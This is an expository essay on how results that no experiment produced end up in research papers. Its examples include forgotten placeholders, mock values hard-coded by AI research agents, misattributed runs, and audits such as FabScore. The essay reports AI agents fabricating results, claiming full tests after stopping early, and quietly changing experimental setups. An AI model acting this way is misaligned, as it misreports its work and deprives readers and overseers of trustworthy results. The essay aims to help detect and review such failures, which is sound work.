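The first row comes from a randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, with 16 programmers and 246 real tasks. Outside experts made even less accurate forecasts than the programmers, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. After finishing the tasks, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the 19% no longer describes how AI affects programmers' work, but the size of the forecasting error is still instructive.

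The expected sepsis figures began as a measurement. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and other hospitals turned that result into a projection when they relied on it for their own patients. In one large health system, the alerts missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

Some of the comparisons are between different measures or conditions. DAX's maker advertised time saved per encounter, whereas the study measured documentation time. IBM claimed that its cancer software agreed with a panel of doctors in up to 96% of lung cancer cases. Lobentanzer contrasts this with a later figure of 48.9%, but that figure comes from a study of colon cancer that used a strict definition of agreement. Under a looser definition, the figure was 65.8%.

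Some of the errors are underestimates. In a trial with one short, self-contained programming task, people who used an AI assistant finished 56% faster but estimated their own gain at about 35%. Lobentanzer describes the overall gap as systematic, and the proposed mechanisms, such as the time people spend checking AI output, are plausible. But we cannot infer from a review of selected cases what share of all forecasts fail, and none of these cases concerns a safety method.

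Other researchers have tested whether language models can predict the results of AI experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a model reads about two research ideas and has to pick the one that works better on a set of benchmarks. Without special training, leading models at the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing. By May 2026, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had found that inexpensive models trained to make this kind of comparison could match or beat leading general models.

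*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), from Amazon and four universities, used records of more than 2,600 experiments on training and running AI models. Giving a language model knowledge from earlier experiments improved its predictions of new ones in the same setting, raising the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. When models used such predictions to choose experiments, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger.

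Predictions of AI experiments are therefore getting better, and are already useful for deciding what to try first. But choosing or ranking ideas is easier than predicting the numbers in a results table. A forecaster who expects three methods to score 95%, 90% and 85% has ranked them perfectly even if they actually score 60%, 40% and 20%.

In these tests, a model may also have read the paper whose result it is supposed to predict, in which case a correct answer shows only that it remembers the result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* therefore includes a test on unpublished projects. Memorization is harder to avoid if researchers hide part of a published safety paper and ask a model to fill it in. They can ask the model whether it recognizes the paper, but it may say yes even if the paper appeared after its training ended. They can ask it to name the authors,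 but a lucky guess is likely if the team is well known or a surname is common. A model that proposes the same experiment as the paper has also not necessarily predicted the experiment's result.

### Safeguards that companies promise

Large AI developers publish a kind of expected result in their safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. A framework typically names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will have in place if a model reaches it. Anyone reassured by this is predicting that the company will do what it describes and that the safeguards will then be sufficient. If the first prediction has an 80% chance of being right and the second has a 70% chance given the first, the chance of adequate protection is 56%.

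*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist. A company scores 0% if its framework does not mention the subject, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher assessed each section first, and two others then reviewed all the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

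Three of the criteria concern evidence that the planned safeguards will meet the thresholds the company has set.

| Planned safeguards | Highest score for evidence | Basis for that score |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of the model | 50% (Amazon) | Formal methods that verify some of the measures |
| Protection against misuse | 25% (six companies) | Various plans to assess or stress-test the measures |
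| Protection against loss of control | 50% (OpenAI) | A list of properties that the safeguards should ensure |

Stelling and colleagues conclude that no company proves that its security or misuse safeguards are sufficient. The third row is weaker than it looks because OpenAI received half marks for stating goals that the researchers say are not measurable thresholds. The other 11 companies scored 10% or less on that criterion.

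Many of the promises would also be hard to prove broken. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its misuse safeguards, such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) below 1%. If a company promises only to reduce risk to "moderate levels", as Meta did in its framework, no later measurement can clearly show that it has failed.

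The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. For instance, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual published report, despite having committed to share evaluation results. The method also records only whether a commitment exists, so a company can score well for defining a threshold that is far too high. The researchers disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

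Some of the documents have changed since the assessment. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) list a version 3.4 from July 2026 and a new Meta framework from October 2026.

Companies should still describe safeguards they have not yet built. Dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than anyone expects, and publishing a plan beforehand gives outsiders time to object. It also lets them see if the company later weakens the plan.

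### The case for publishing predictions

The same reasoning applies to research papers. Once authors have said what they expect, a different result counts against them, and other people can do the experiment. This especially helps researchers who have an idea but cannot afford to train a large model. A test by someone with no stake in the idea may also be more convincing.

Some predictions test a theory more severely than others. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes software that restricts what AI agents can do inside a company's applications, and it lists hypotheses written before any data was collected. One is that safeguards enforced by code will intercept nearly 100% of unsafe actions, which is almost true by construction if the code works. Another is that switching off one layer of protection will increase the kind of failure that layer targets, while perhaps leaving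 other kinds unchanged. This could easily be false, for instance if a different layer was preventing those failures. The paper also predicts that routine tasks will take longer with the safeguards in place.

*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of the harm language models do by leaving things out of medical answers, lists such predictions beside their outcomes. The paper reports that the data supported five of its eight hypotheses, partly supported one and did not support two. One unsupported hypothesis was that a gap the benchmark measures would correlate with a ranking of the models by safety. The correlation was only 0.10 (p = 0.475).

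The first hypothesis, that harmful omissions are systemic, held for all six models when the researchers gave empty answers from GPT-5.2 the worst possible score. Their originally registered analysis excluded empty answers, and under it the hypothesis held for only five of the six models, with a p-value of 0.08 for GPT-5.2.

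## How do numbers that no experiment produced get into papers?

A projected result does little harm as long as readers know it is a projection. A placeholder value, which is a number used in a table or script until a measured one is available, can lose its label simply because nobody remembers to replace the number.

### From a placeholder to a finding

Suppose the makers of the hypothetical filter want to report what share of harmful requests in Spanish it blocks. The Spanish requests have not arrived yet, so a programmer tests the code for averages, error bars and tables with a made-up value of 0.95, plus a little random noise to make the five runs differ. This is a sensible way to check that the code works. But the programmer then turns to other work without removing the line, and later parts of the project use the made-up value.

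| Where the number appears | What it looks like there |
|---|---|
| Evaluation script | 0.95 plus random noise, with the comment "replace when the Spanish requests arrive" |
| Results file | 0.961, 0.932, 0.957, 0.944, 0.972 |
| Table in the paper | 95.3 ± 1.6% |
| Text of the paper | "Over five runs, the filter blocked 95.3% of harmful requests in Spanish." |

The only warning that the values are placeholders is a comment in the script, which isn't carried into the results. Whoever writes the text sees five slightly different values, as they would from five real runs. Without the added noise, all five would be exactly 0.95, which would have been the best clue that they weren't measured. The noise also makes significance tests meaningless. If a rival filter has a placeholder of 0.80 with similar noise, comparing the two gives a p-value far below 0.001, but only because the placeholders were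 set to different numbers.

The 95.3% figure is true by construction because the script never runs the filter. The script would have produced about the same number with any filter, or with none.

Something similar seems to have happened in a paper on catalysts submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI systems as the main authors. The project needed to check its candidate materials with density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a material's properties from quantum mechanics. According to Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on the submission, the code contained the comment "Mock DFT results for demonstration". Below it, the code set each candidate's formation energy to −0.5 plus a random number between −0.3 and 0.3. Every candidate therefore got a negative formation energy, which normally means a compound is more stable than its separate elements. On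 a second measure of stability, the random numbers would have given about a quarter of the candidates a perfect score of zero.

The auditor, an AI coding agent, concluded that the submitted code had not generated the reported results. The comment openly calls the values mock results, so this looks more like a forgotten label than an attempt to hide something.

### Why AI-written papers are prone to this

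An AI research agent usually has to deliver a finished paper, but it may find halfway through that it cannot do the experiment. *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-written papers together with their code and found that AI research systems tend to generate mock data when they cannot locate the real dataset, and may hard-code a value (write it directly into the program) when a measure is too complex to implement. A person could do the same. Either could instead report that the experiment was not possible, but a paper without results looks like a failure to complete the agent's task.

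Memory probably matters too. A programmer who typed 0.95 into the code in the morning will probably recognize it in a table that evening, but an AI system may write the code in one session and the text in another, where it sees only the results file.

Readers are also in a worse position. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that people often read an agent's report without seeing the code, logs and intermediate files behind it.

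These are good reasons to expect more such numbers in AI-written papers, but neither study compares AI-written papers with papers by people, who also make many reporting errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. People also leave placeholders in. For example, the abstract of *FabScore* on Google's research site ends with "This is a placeholder" written three times.

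### What FabScore found

FabScore is a procedure in which an AI coding agent compares a paper with its code. It has four stages:

1. **Result extraction.** The agent lists every numerical result in the paper's tables and results section, and every figure, as a separate claim.
2. **Static analysis.** It reads the code and any stored logs, without running anything, and looks for support or contradictions.
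3. **Code execution.** It runs the relevant experiments for claims that reading alone could not settle.
4. **Verdict generation.** It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 144 AI-generated papers containing 6,978 claims.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, logs or a new run support the claim. | 50.0% |
| No code files | The agent found no relevant code. | 28.8%, together with the next row |
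| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant code exists, but too little to decide. | included above |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those the paper describes. | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure. | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported result differs from what the run produced. | 3.0% |

The last three rows add up to 21.2%. "Fabrication" here means a mismatch between the paper and its code or logs, whatever the reason. The instructions to the coding agent describe hard-coding a result as "deliberate malfeasance", but a constant in a script looks the same whether someone meant to deceive or forgot to replace it.

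Chen and colleagues had a language model sort the mismatches by cause. Among the 1,174 claims with experiment fabrication, the most common cause was simulated or hard-coded values replacing part of the experiment (44.6%), followed by formulas that gave incorrect values (24.0%) and steps that ran differently from the paper's description (18.8%). Of the 99 claims with data fabrication, 64.6% used synthetic or mock data instead of the real data the paper described. Together, simulated, hard-coded and mock values account for about 590 claims, or 40% of everything judged fabricated. In most of the other cases, the researchers' code did produce a result, but from a different experiment than the paper describes, or the paper printed a different number. For example, one paper claimed an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but its results file recorded 2.2.

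The rates varied widely by the source of the papers. AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS are fully automated research systems, while people took part in the conference submissions.

| Source | Papers | Verified | Not settled | Judged fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
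| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers look better than they should because FabScore left more than two thirds of their claims unresolved. It classified 37% of the claims it could resolve as fabricated, compared with 64% for the rejected papers.

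FARS is the newest system and has by far the lowest rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models and a more elaborate division of work among its agents may explain this. They attribute AI Scientist's fairly low rate to its fixed datasets and code templates, which leave less to improvise. Both explanations are plausible, but the systems differ in several ways at once. None of the rates is specific to safety research.

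The overall 21.2% also depends on a fairly small number of papers. One hard-coded line can produce every number in a table, so if one claim in a paper is fabricated, others tend to be too. In the Agents4Science submissions, all 1,027 claims judged fabricated came from 38 papers.

Six AI researchers checked the fabrications that FabScore had detected in 30 of the papers, with two researchers reviewing each case. They confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications, a precision of 98.6%, and agreed with FabScore on the type of fabrication in 119 of those 142 (84%).

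Chen and colleagues did not measure FabScore's recall, the share of all fabrications that it detects, because someone would have had to find every fabrication by hand. But they also ran the procedure on the same 30 papers with a second coding agent, Codex. Codex raised more false alarms, but 270 of its 337 detections were confirmed, nearly twice the 142 confirmed for the version used in the main results. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, the main version found at most 53% of the fabrications in those papers, and the true fabrication rate could be well above 21.2%.

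### What AI reviewers missed

According to Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*, three AI reviewers scored each submission from 1 to 6. Chen and colleagues used a language model to check whether these reviewers had raised any concern about the claims that FabScore labeled as fabricated.

| Type of fabrication | Detected by FabScore | Also questioned by a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 51.9% |
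| Experiment | 883 | 10.2% |
| Result | 117 | 32.5% |
| All | 1,027 | 13.8% |

The reviewers did worst on experiment fabrication, which is the most common type and includes hard-coded values. This is unsurprising, since of the 49 reviews that questioned such a claim, 63.3% had noticed a contradiction within the paper and only 4.1% a mismatch between text and code. The 95.3% in the invented example contradicts nothing else in its paper, so a reviewer who reads only the text, human or AI, has almost no chance of catching it.

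Someone who reads the code has a much better chance of spotting numbers that no experiment produced, and reading it can also clear a paper. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for a study of group polarization among AI agents rated the study low risk and found that the code appeared to reproduce the reported statistics.

### A case from alignment research

Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, propose that people and AI systems should adapt to each other, whereas most work on alignment tries to change AI systems to suit people. They call their method Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA). In their main experiment, an AI has to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles. It sees only a 3-by-3 patch, but it gets advice from a neural network that sees the whole map and stands in for a human partner. Each attempt, or episode, lasts at most 80 steps.

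Li and Song report that the pair succeeded 85.5 ± 4.5% of the time with BiCA and 70.3 ± 5.7% with a baseline in which only the AI adapts. They also write in the abstract that mutual adaptation "unexpectedly improved safety".

The paper defines the success rate as the fraction of episodes that reach the goal within the step limit. Chen and colleagues examined the code of the Agents4Science submission with this result and report that the script meant to measure success starts from a constant, 0.85, and adds random noise from a bell curve. If they are right, the 85.5% is no evidence about BiCA, because a network that had learned nothing would have scored about the same. Noise with a spread of 4.5 points could easily move an average from 85 to 85.5.

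The finding concerns the code submitted with the conference paper, and the code behind the preprint may differ. Chen and colleagues chose this submission as one of their published examples, but it was not among the 30 papers in the human evaluation. Li and Song do not seem to have replied publicly.

A table in the preprint is also hard to reconcile with the 85.5% success rate. It covers 15 ablations, versions of BiCA with one part changed, such as a larger network or a looser limit on how far each partner may adapt. Their success rates run from 3.1% to 15.6%, far below that of a baseline with several parts missing. It would be strange if every small change did this much damage, including pairs of changes in opposite directions. Much shorter training of the variants could explain the low rates.

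The stated number of episodes doesn't match the table either. According to the appendix, each variant ran for 100 episodes with each of five random seeds. A success rate over 500 episodes has to be a multiple of 0.2%, and none of the rates in the table is. They are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests 32 episodes per variant. These rates at least look like they came from real episodes, and the highest is 5 successes in 32.

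In the same table, four variants have exactly 0.500 on both of the paper's alignment scores, while the other 11 range from 0.300 to 0.332 on one and from 0.521 to 0.548 on the other. These eight identical values look like a default that the software returned without computing anything. One of the four variants doesn't penalize help from an instructor network, and Li and Song write that this change improves success in unfamiliar conditions "without hurting alignment". If the 0.500 is a default, no measurement supports the claim about alignment.

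### Scores that favored BiCA by design

Some of BiCA's other advantages would be hard to interpret even if every number were a real measurement. One of its components, the mapper, translates the human stand-in's internal representations into the AI's. Training penalizes poor representation alignment, and the paper then scores representation alignment with the same terms:

training penalty = D + (1 − ρ)

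representation score = 1 − normalized value of (D + (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is a correlation between the stand-in's representations and the AI's, and D is a distance between the stand-in's representations and the mapper's translation of them. BiCA therefore trains on the measure that later scores it, like the chatbot that shared a judge with its own test. D, as printed, also doesn't involve the AI's representations. A mapper that copied its input would make D zero, the best possible value.

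This score makes up one fifth of the Bidirectional Alignment Score, on which Li and Song report 68.9% for BiCA and 56.5% for the baseline. Several other measures also concern components that the baseline lacks.

| Measure | BiCA | Baseline | What the baseline has switched off or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual adaptation rate | 89.6% | 27.2% | The human stand-in's behavior is fixed. |
| Protocol convergence | 84.3% | 19.5% | It does not learn a communication protocol. |
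| Representation alignment | 76.4% | 30.1% | It has no mapper. |
| Teaching effectiveness | 91.2% | 45.3% | It has no instructor. |

Switching a component off and checking that the related measure falls is a reasonable way to show that the measure responds to the component, but it doesn't show that the component is useful. To show that, Li and Song need an outcome that the system could achieve with or without the component, and the obvious one is reaching the goal. According to Chen and colleagues, the script used a constant for that result.

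The safety claim has even less support. The abstract and conclusion report a 23% improvement in "out-of-distribution robustness", meaning performance in conditions unlike those of training, but no table compares BiCA with the baseline on this measure. The paper defines safety as the success rate in those conditions minus collisions and a penalty for miscalibrated confidence. A real 23% improvement would therefore mean that two neural networks navigate unfamiliar grids better, which is useful to know but doesn't show that people who work with an AI are safer.

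Li and Song disclose that GPT and Claude drafted most of the code, that human researchers reviewed, debugged and validated all of it, and that Gemini and GPT helped with the manuscript. If the script is as Chen and colleagues describe it, the constant was still there after that review. The conference, Agents4Science, invited people to look for such mistakes, and its *AI Capabilities* page told participants, "We anticipate that errors will happen, and studying them will be instructive."

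### Real numbers from the wrong run

A number in a paper can also be wrong even though an experiment produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied how often this explains the failures of AI research agents, using a public benchmark called *Into the Unknown*. In the benchmark, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. A language model judged each of the 135 submissions four times, and only 21 passed its check of research integrity.

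Most of the failures were mismatches between the paper and the work it described. In 52% of cases the paper did not agree with the code, and in 38% its numbers were not traceable. In one typical case, a paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320. Only 1% of cases failed the check for hard-coded values.

The researchers then labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were not results, such as chosen settings. Of the remaining 211:

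- 158 were traceable to a recorded result for the quantity the paper described.
- 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.
- 6 did not appear in the available files as results.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) came from the wrong source. The researchers deliberately included many well-supported numbers in the sample, and correcting for this lowers their estimate of the share to 81%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 53 unsupported numbers. The other 6 were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from earlier literature.

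| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| The error of the proposed method, 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different run |
| The fidelity of the proposed method, 0.9992 | The fidelity of the baseline |
| An average over three seeds | The value for a single seed |
| A multiplier for computing overhead, 1.57 | A timing of 1.57 seconds |

Some misattribution errors matter more than others. Giving the proposed method the baseline's score, for example, could reverse a paper's conclusion or hide that the method made no difference. A misattributed value can be corrected from existing results files, whereas replacing a hard-coded placeholder requires running the missing experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting values into papers directly from the results files instead of retyping them, which they expect would remove most of the misattribution they saw.

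FabScore's instructions classify a number from the wrong run as result fabrication, so some of that 3.0% is misattribution. Even so, hard-coded values were a leading problem in the papers that Chen and colleagues examined but were nearly absent from these.

One likely reason is that the agents were newer and had a working computing environment for each task. OpenAI's astra-6 never submitted a paper that disagreed with its code, but six of the other agents did so in 56% to 84% of cases. The judge was an OpenAI model, but a second judge, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' submissions. The second judge was more lenient overall, passing 12 of 30 submissions where the first had passed 6.

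Another possible reason is that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked whether a results file supports each number, which they note does not establish whether the underlying experiment was sound. A script that draws a random number and saves it as "success rate" produces such a file. The invented 95.3% would have counted as traceable, and only the judge's separate criterion for hard-coded values might have caught it. Tracing a number therefore also requires checking the code that wrote the results file.

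## How can a reviewer tell which kind of evidence a paper offers?

Reviewers often have only the paper to go on, and a table of results looks much the same whether its numbers come from an experiment, a forecast or a placeholder someone forgot to replace. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) illustrates this with two small tables of test scores, both invented, and asks readers which one is real. It concludes that peer review assesses whether results are plausible, not whether they are authentic.

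A reviewer can't tell from the numbers alone whether a result could have gone badly, but can often work it out from the paper's description of how the authors got them.

### Six steps

1. List the safety claims. They are usually in the title, abstract and conclusion, where the wording is often stronger than in the results section.
2. Find the number or proof behind each claim. Some claims have neither. Others have a number that covers only part of the claim, such as a test on English requests for a claim about all requests.
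3. Ask what result would have counted against the claim, and whether the setup allowed it. It helps to imagine that the safeguard is useless and work out which numbers in the paper would change.
4. Ask who wrote the test cases, and who or what decided whether each one passed. If either came from the system under test, the result may be true by construction.
5. Trace the number to a run with a date, a model version, a log and the code that wrote the log.
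6. Compare the strength of the wording with the kind of support.

A reviewer needs only the paper for steps 1 to 4. These steps can make step 5 unnecessary, because if a useless safeguard would have got the same score, even complete logs can show only that the test took place.

Searching the files for a number is not enough to trace it, because a simple search would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. Their checker also compares the words around a number with the label of its possible source. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and the annotators could trace most of the others (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A reviewer who can't trace a number should therefore ask the authors where it came from rather than conclude that it is false.

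Step 6 depends heavily on the verb. "The filter blocked 95% of requests" reports a run, "we expect the filter to block 95%" is a prediction, and "the filter blocks 95%" could be either. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) applies a similar distinction to language models that claim to have run a calculation. An answer counts as fabricated if it asserts a completed run as fact, and as honest if it hedges, states an intention or works out the result by hand. Two automated annotators agreed on 25 of the 26 answers they judged, and two experts confirmed all ten that the procedure classified as fabricated. The distinction therefore seems clear enough for different readers to apply consistently.

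### An invented paper with three tables

A hypothetical paper describes a guard for an AI agent that maintains a company's servers. The agent proposes commands, and the guard refuses any command that matches one of 30 rules, such as a rule against deleting backups. The paper has three tables of results:

- The guard blocked 600 of 600 dangerous commands. The authors generated 20 commands from each of their own rules.
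- The software passed 48 of 48 unit tests.
- The expected reductions in harm are 80% for deleted data, 60% for leaked data and 46% for outages, or 62% on average.

The abstract contains one safety claim for each table, and all three need to change.

| Result | What the reviewer may conclude | Sentence in the abstract | Accurate replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 600 blocked | The code applies its rules correctly to these commands. | "The guard blocks 100% of dangerous commands." | "The guard blocked all 600 commands that we generated from its own rules." |
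| 48 of 48 passed | The software gives the expected output on 48 chosen inputs. | "Extensive testing verifies that the guard is safe." | "The software passes 48 unit tests." |
| 62% expected | The authors believe that the guard will help, and by roughly how much. | "The guard reduces harmful incidents by 62%." | "We expect the guard to reduce harmful incidents but have not measured this." |

Every command came from a rule, so only a bug could have let a dangerous one through and lowered the 100%. The most useful additional experiment would be to ask system administrators who have never seen the rules to write 200 dangerous commands and 200 ordinary ones. If the guard blocked 150 of the dangerous commands and 10 of the ordinary ones, a block would multiply the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.75/0.05 = 15. The authors' 600 commands cannot provide this figure because they include no ordinary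 commands and no dangers the authors didn't think of.

The unit tests could have failed, so the reviewer should look at what they check. Suppose 31 of them check that the rules load correctly, 9 check the log, and only 8 give the guard a command it should refuse. Then 40 of the 48 would pass even if the guard refused nothing. The best addition is to plant faults in the software, including a guard that refuses nothing, and report how many the tests catch. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a real case, a bug in scientific software that earlier tests of agreement had missed. Researchers found it only when they ran the software on thousands of synthetic datasets with known results.

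The forecast 62% reduction in incidents is based only on the authors' opinion. To test it, they could run the agent on the same tasks with and without the guard, using copies of the servers, and count the incidents. If incidents occur in 10% of tasks without the guard and the forecast is right, they will occur in 3.8% with it. About 260 tasks in each condition would then give them an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They should also count how many tasks the agent completes, since a guard that blocks everything would prevent every incident.

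If the authors can run only one of these experiments, the reviewer should ask for the last one, because it is the only one that measures harm. It would also reveal rules that are missing or too strict.

### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Some features of a paper are good reasons to look more closely, but all of them can occur in honest, careful work.

| Warning sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
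|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scores | The test cases came from the system's own rules. | The task is easy, or the score describes a rule that software enforces exactly. | The origin of the test cases |
| Identical spreads, such as ± 1.6 in every row | A placeholder script added the same noise to every value. | The tests were the same size and the scores were similar. | The result of each run |
| No failed cases | A script discarded failures before counting. | The authors had no space, or put the failures in an appendix. | All the outputs, including errors |
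| Future tense in a results section | Nobody has run the experiment. | The authors wrote the text before the run and forgot to revise it. | The log of the run |
| Missing run dates or model versions | The numbers cannot be tied to a run. | The authors removed details for anonymous review. | Dates and exact model names |

Identical spreads are not necessarily suspicious. If two filters block 85% and 86% of 500 requests, both standard errors round to 1.6 percentage points.

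A perfect score can also have a different cause from the one a reviewer suspects. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave AI research systems a classification task in which they had deliberately made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a legitimate method should score at most about 80% or 70%. But one system, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in 3 of its 20 runs.

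In the suspicious runs, the system had often used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and the resulting papers sometimes failed to mention this. The researchers found no sign that it had looked at the test answers. The perfect scores were a good reason to investigate, but a reviewer who had accused the system of looking at the answers would have been wrong.

### Detecting fabricated tables from their numbers

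Software can look for subtler signs. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tried to detect papers whose results tables a language model had made up. They collected 1,012 recent human-written papers on natural language processing and had GPT-4o write 976 more. They gave GPT-4o a template and abstracts of related papers, but it ran no experiments.

Their central idea is that a language model can easily imitate a table's headings and row labels but has more trouble inventing numbers that fit them. They measure this with perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. The detector calculates it once for the table's text with the numbers hidden, and once for the digits alone:

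mismatch = s(perplexity of the digits − perplexity of the text)

Here s(z) keeps the sign of z and replaces its size with log(1 + |z|), so extreme values don't dominate. A high mismatch means the table looks conventional but its numbers are unusual. For example, rival methods might score in the 70s while the paper's own method scores 98.7, 98.4 and 98.6.

The full detector also uses the shape of the tables and simple patterns in the numbers. Invented numbers tended to be too tidy. In GPT-4o's tables, 42% of columns rose or fell steadily from top to bottom, against 19% in people's tables, and the most common value made up 20% of the numbers, against 11%.

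Huang and colleagues report the detector's accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fabricated paper gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The detector scored 0.987 on new papers from the same sources and 0.883 on papers written by a newer model, GPT-5.2. Three doctoral students who judged 50 separate tables by eye scored about 0.66.

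The mismatch accounts for only part of the 0.987. The mismatch alone scored between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on which language model calculated the perplexity, while the shape of the tables alone scored 0.963. GPT-4o wrote its papers from a template, so the detector may have partly learned what that template's tables look like.

A detector with a good AUROC can also have a high rate of false accusations. Huang and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag 5% of genuine papers, and it flagged 5.4% in both tests. If a conference received 1,000 papers, 20 of them with fabricated tables, that rate would flag about 53 of the 980 genuine papers.

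| | Papers like those in training | Papers by the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fabricated papers flagged | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| Fabricated papers flagged, out of 20 | about 19 | about 4 |
| Genuine papers flagged, out of 980 | about 53 | about 53 |
| Chance that a flagged paper is fabricated | 26% | 8% |

Most of the flagged authors would be innocent even in the better case, and with the newer model more than nine in ten would be. An accusation can do lasting damage to a researcher, whereas somebody can still discover a missed fabrication by examining the code or repeating the experiment.

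The researchers also ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and it flagged 17. If every paper had been genuine and the threshold had worked as intended, the detector would have flagged about 73, so the 17 flags are not evidence that any of the papers contain invented results. Huang and colleagues suggest that unusual tables, errors in extracting them from the files or unfamiliar kinds of paper may explain the high scores. They recommend using the detector only to choose papers for manual review.

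The detector is also poorly suited to finding a single forgotten placeholder, because it takes the median over all the tables in a paper, and one bad table among several good ones will have little effect. It also can't recognize a tautological test, because the numbers in such a test may all be real measurements.

### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues tested how much a reviewer gains from seeing more than the paper. They looked for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting misleading metrics, and selecting results after seeing their test performance. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects by AI research systems, half of which had the fault. Where a fault was rare or absent, they planted it by editing the code and logs.

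Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then judged whether each project had the fault, given either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects it flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects it flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 1.06 | 2.6 |

The last row, calculated from the two above it, shows that a flag based on the paper alone was almost worthless. A flag based on the logs and code as well was useful but still weak evidence. If 10% of projects had a fault, the probability that a project flagged this way had one would be about 22%. The planted faults may also have been easier to find than natural ones, though a newer model would probably do better on both.

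Reviewers often cannot get the records of a paper's runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveys AI research systems and finds that 83% release code but only 38% release random seeds and run records. Without those records, a reviewer can read the code to see what it would do but cannot confirm that it produced the number in the paper.

Comparing a paper with its code is also hard. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real discrepancies that users or other researchers had found, such as a formula that differs between the two, and tested whether 22 language models could find them. The best two models each found 46.7%, and the models especially struggled to notice details that a paper had left out.

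Baumgärtner and Gurevych also give innocent reasons for such discrepancies. One person may have written the paper and another the code. The authors may also have simplified the description to make it readable, or changed the code without updating the text. A mismatch is a good reason to ask which version produced the results, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty.

### Running the experiment again

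Even when a number comes from the right run, that run may not have tested the method. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reproduce published machine learning experiments in 30 runs. They used a framework that records the required data, components and measures beforehand, then checks the numbers, the logic and the structure of the code. By their count, 93% of the runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 had none of the following faults, and some had more than one.

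| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early but claiming a full test | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations. |
| Changing the setup without reporting it | 6 | A trained model failed to download, so the agent trained one from scratch. |
| Replacing the method with something trivial | 5 | The agent looked up exact text matches instead of using a model to generate answers. |
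| Testing at too small a scale | 4 | Simpler networks beat the one that the original paper favored. |
| Recording correct values under the wrong name | 2 | Software could not find the scores. |

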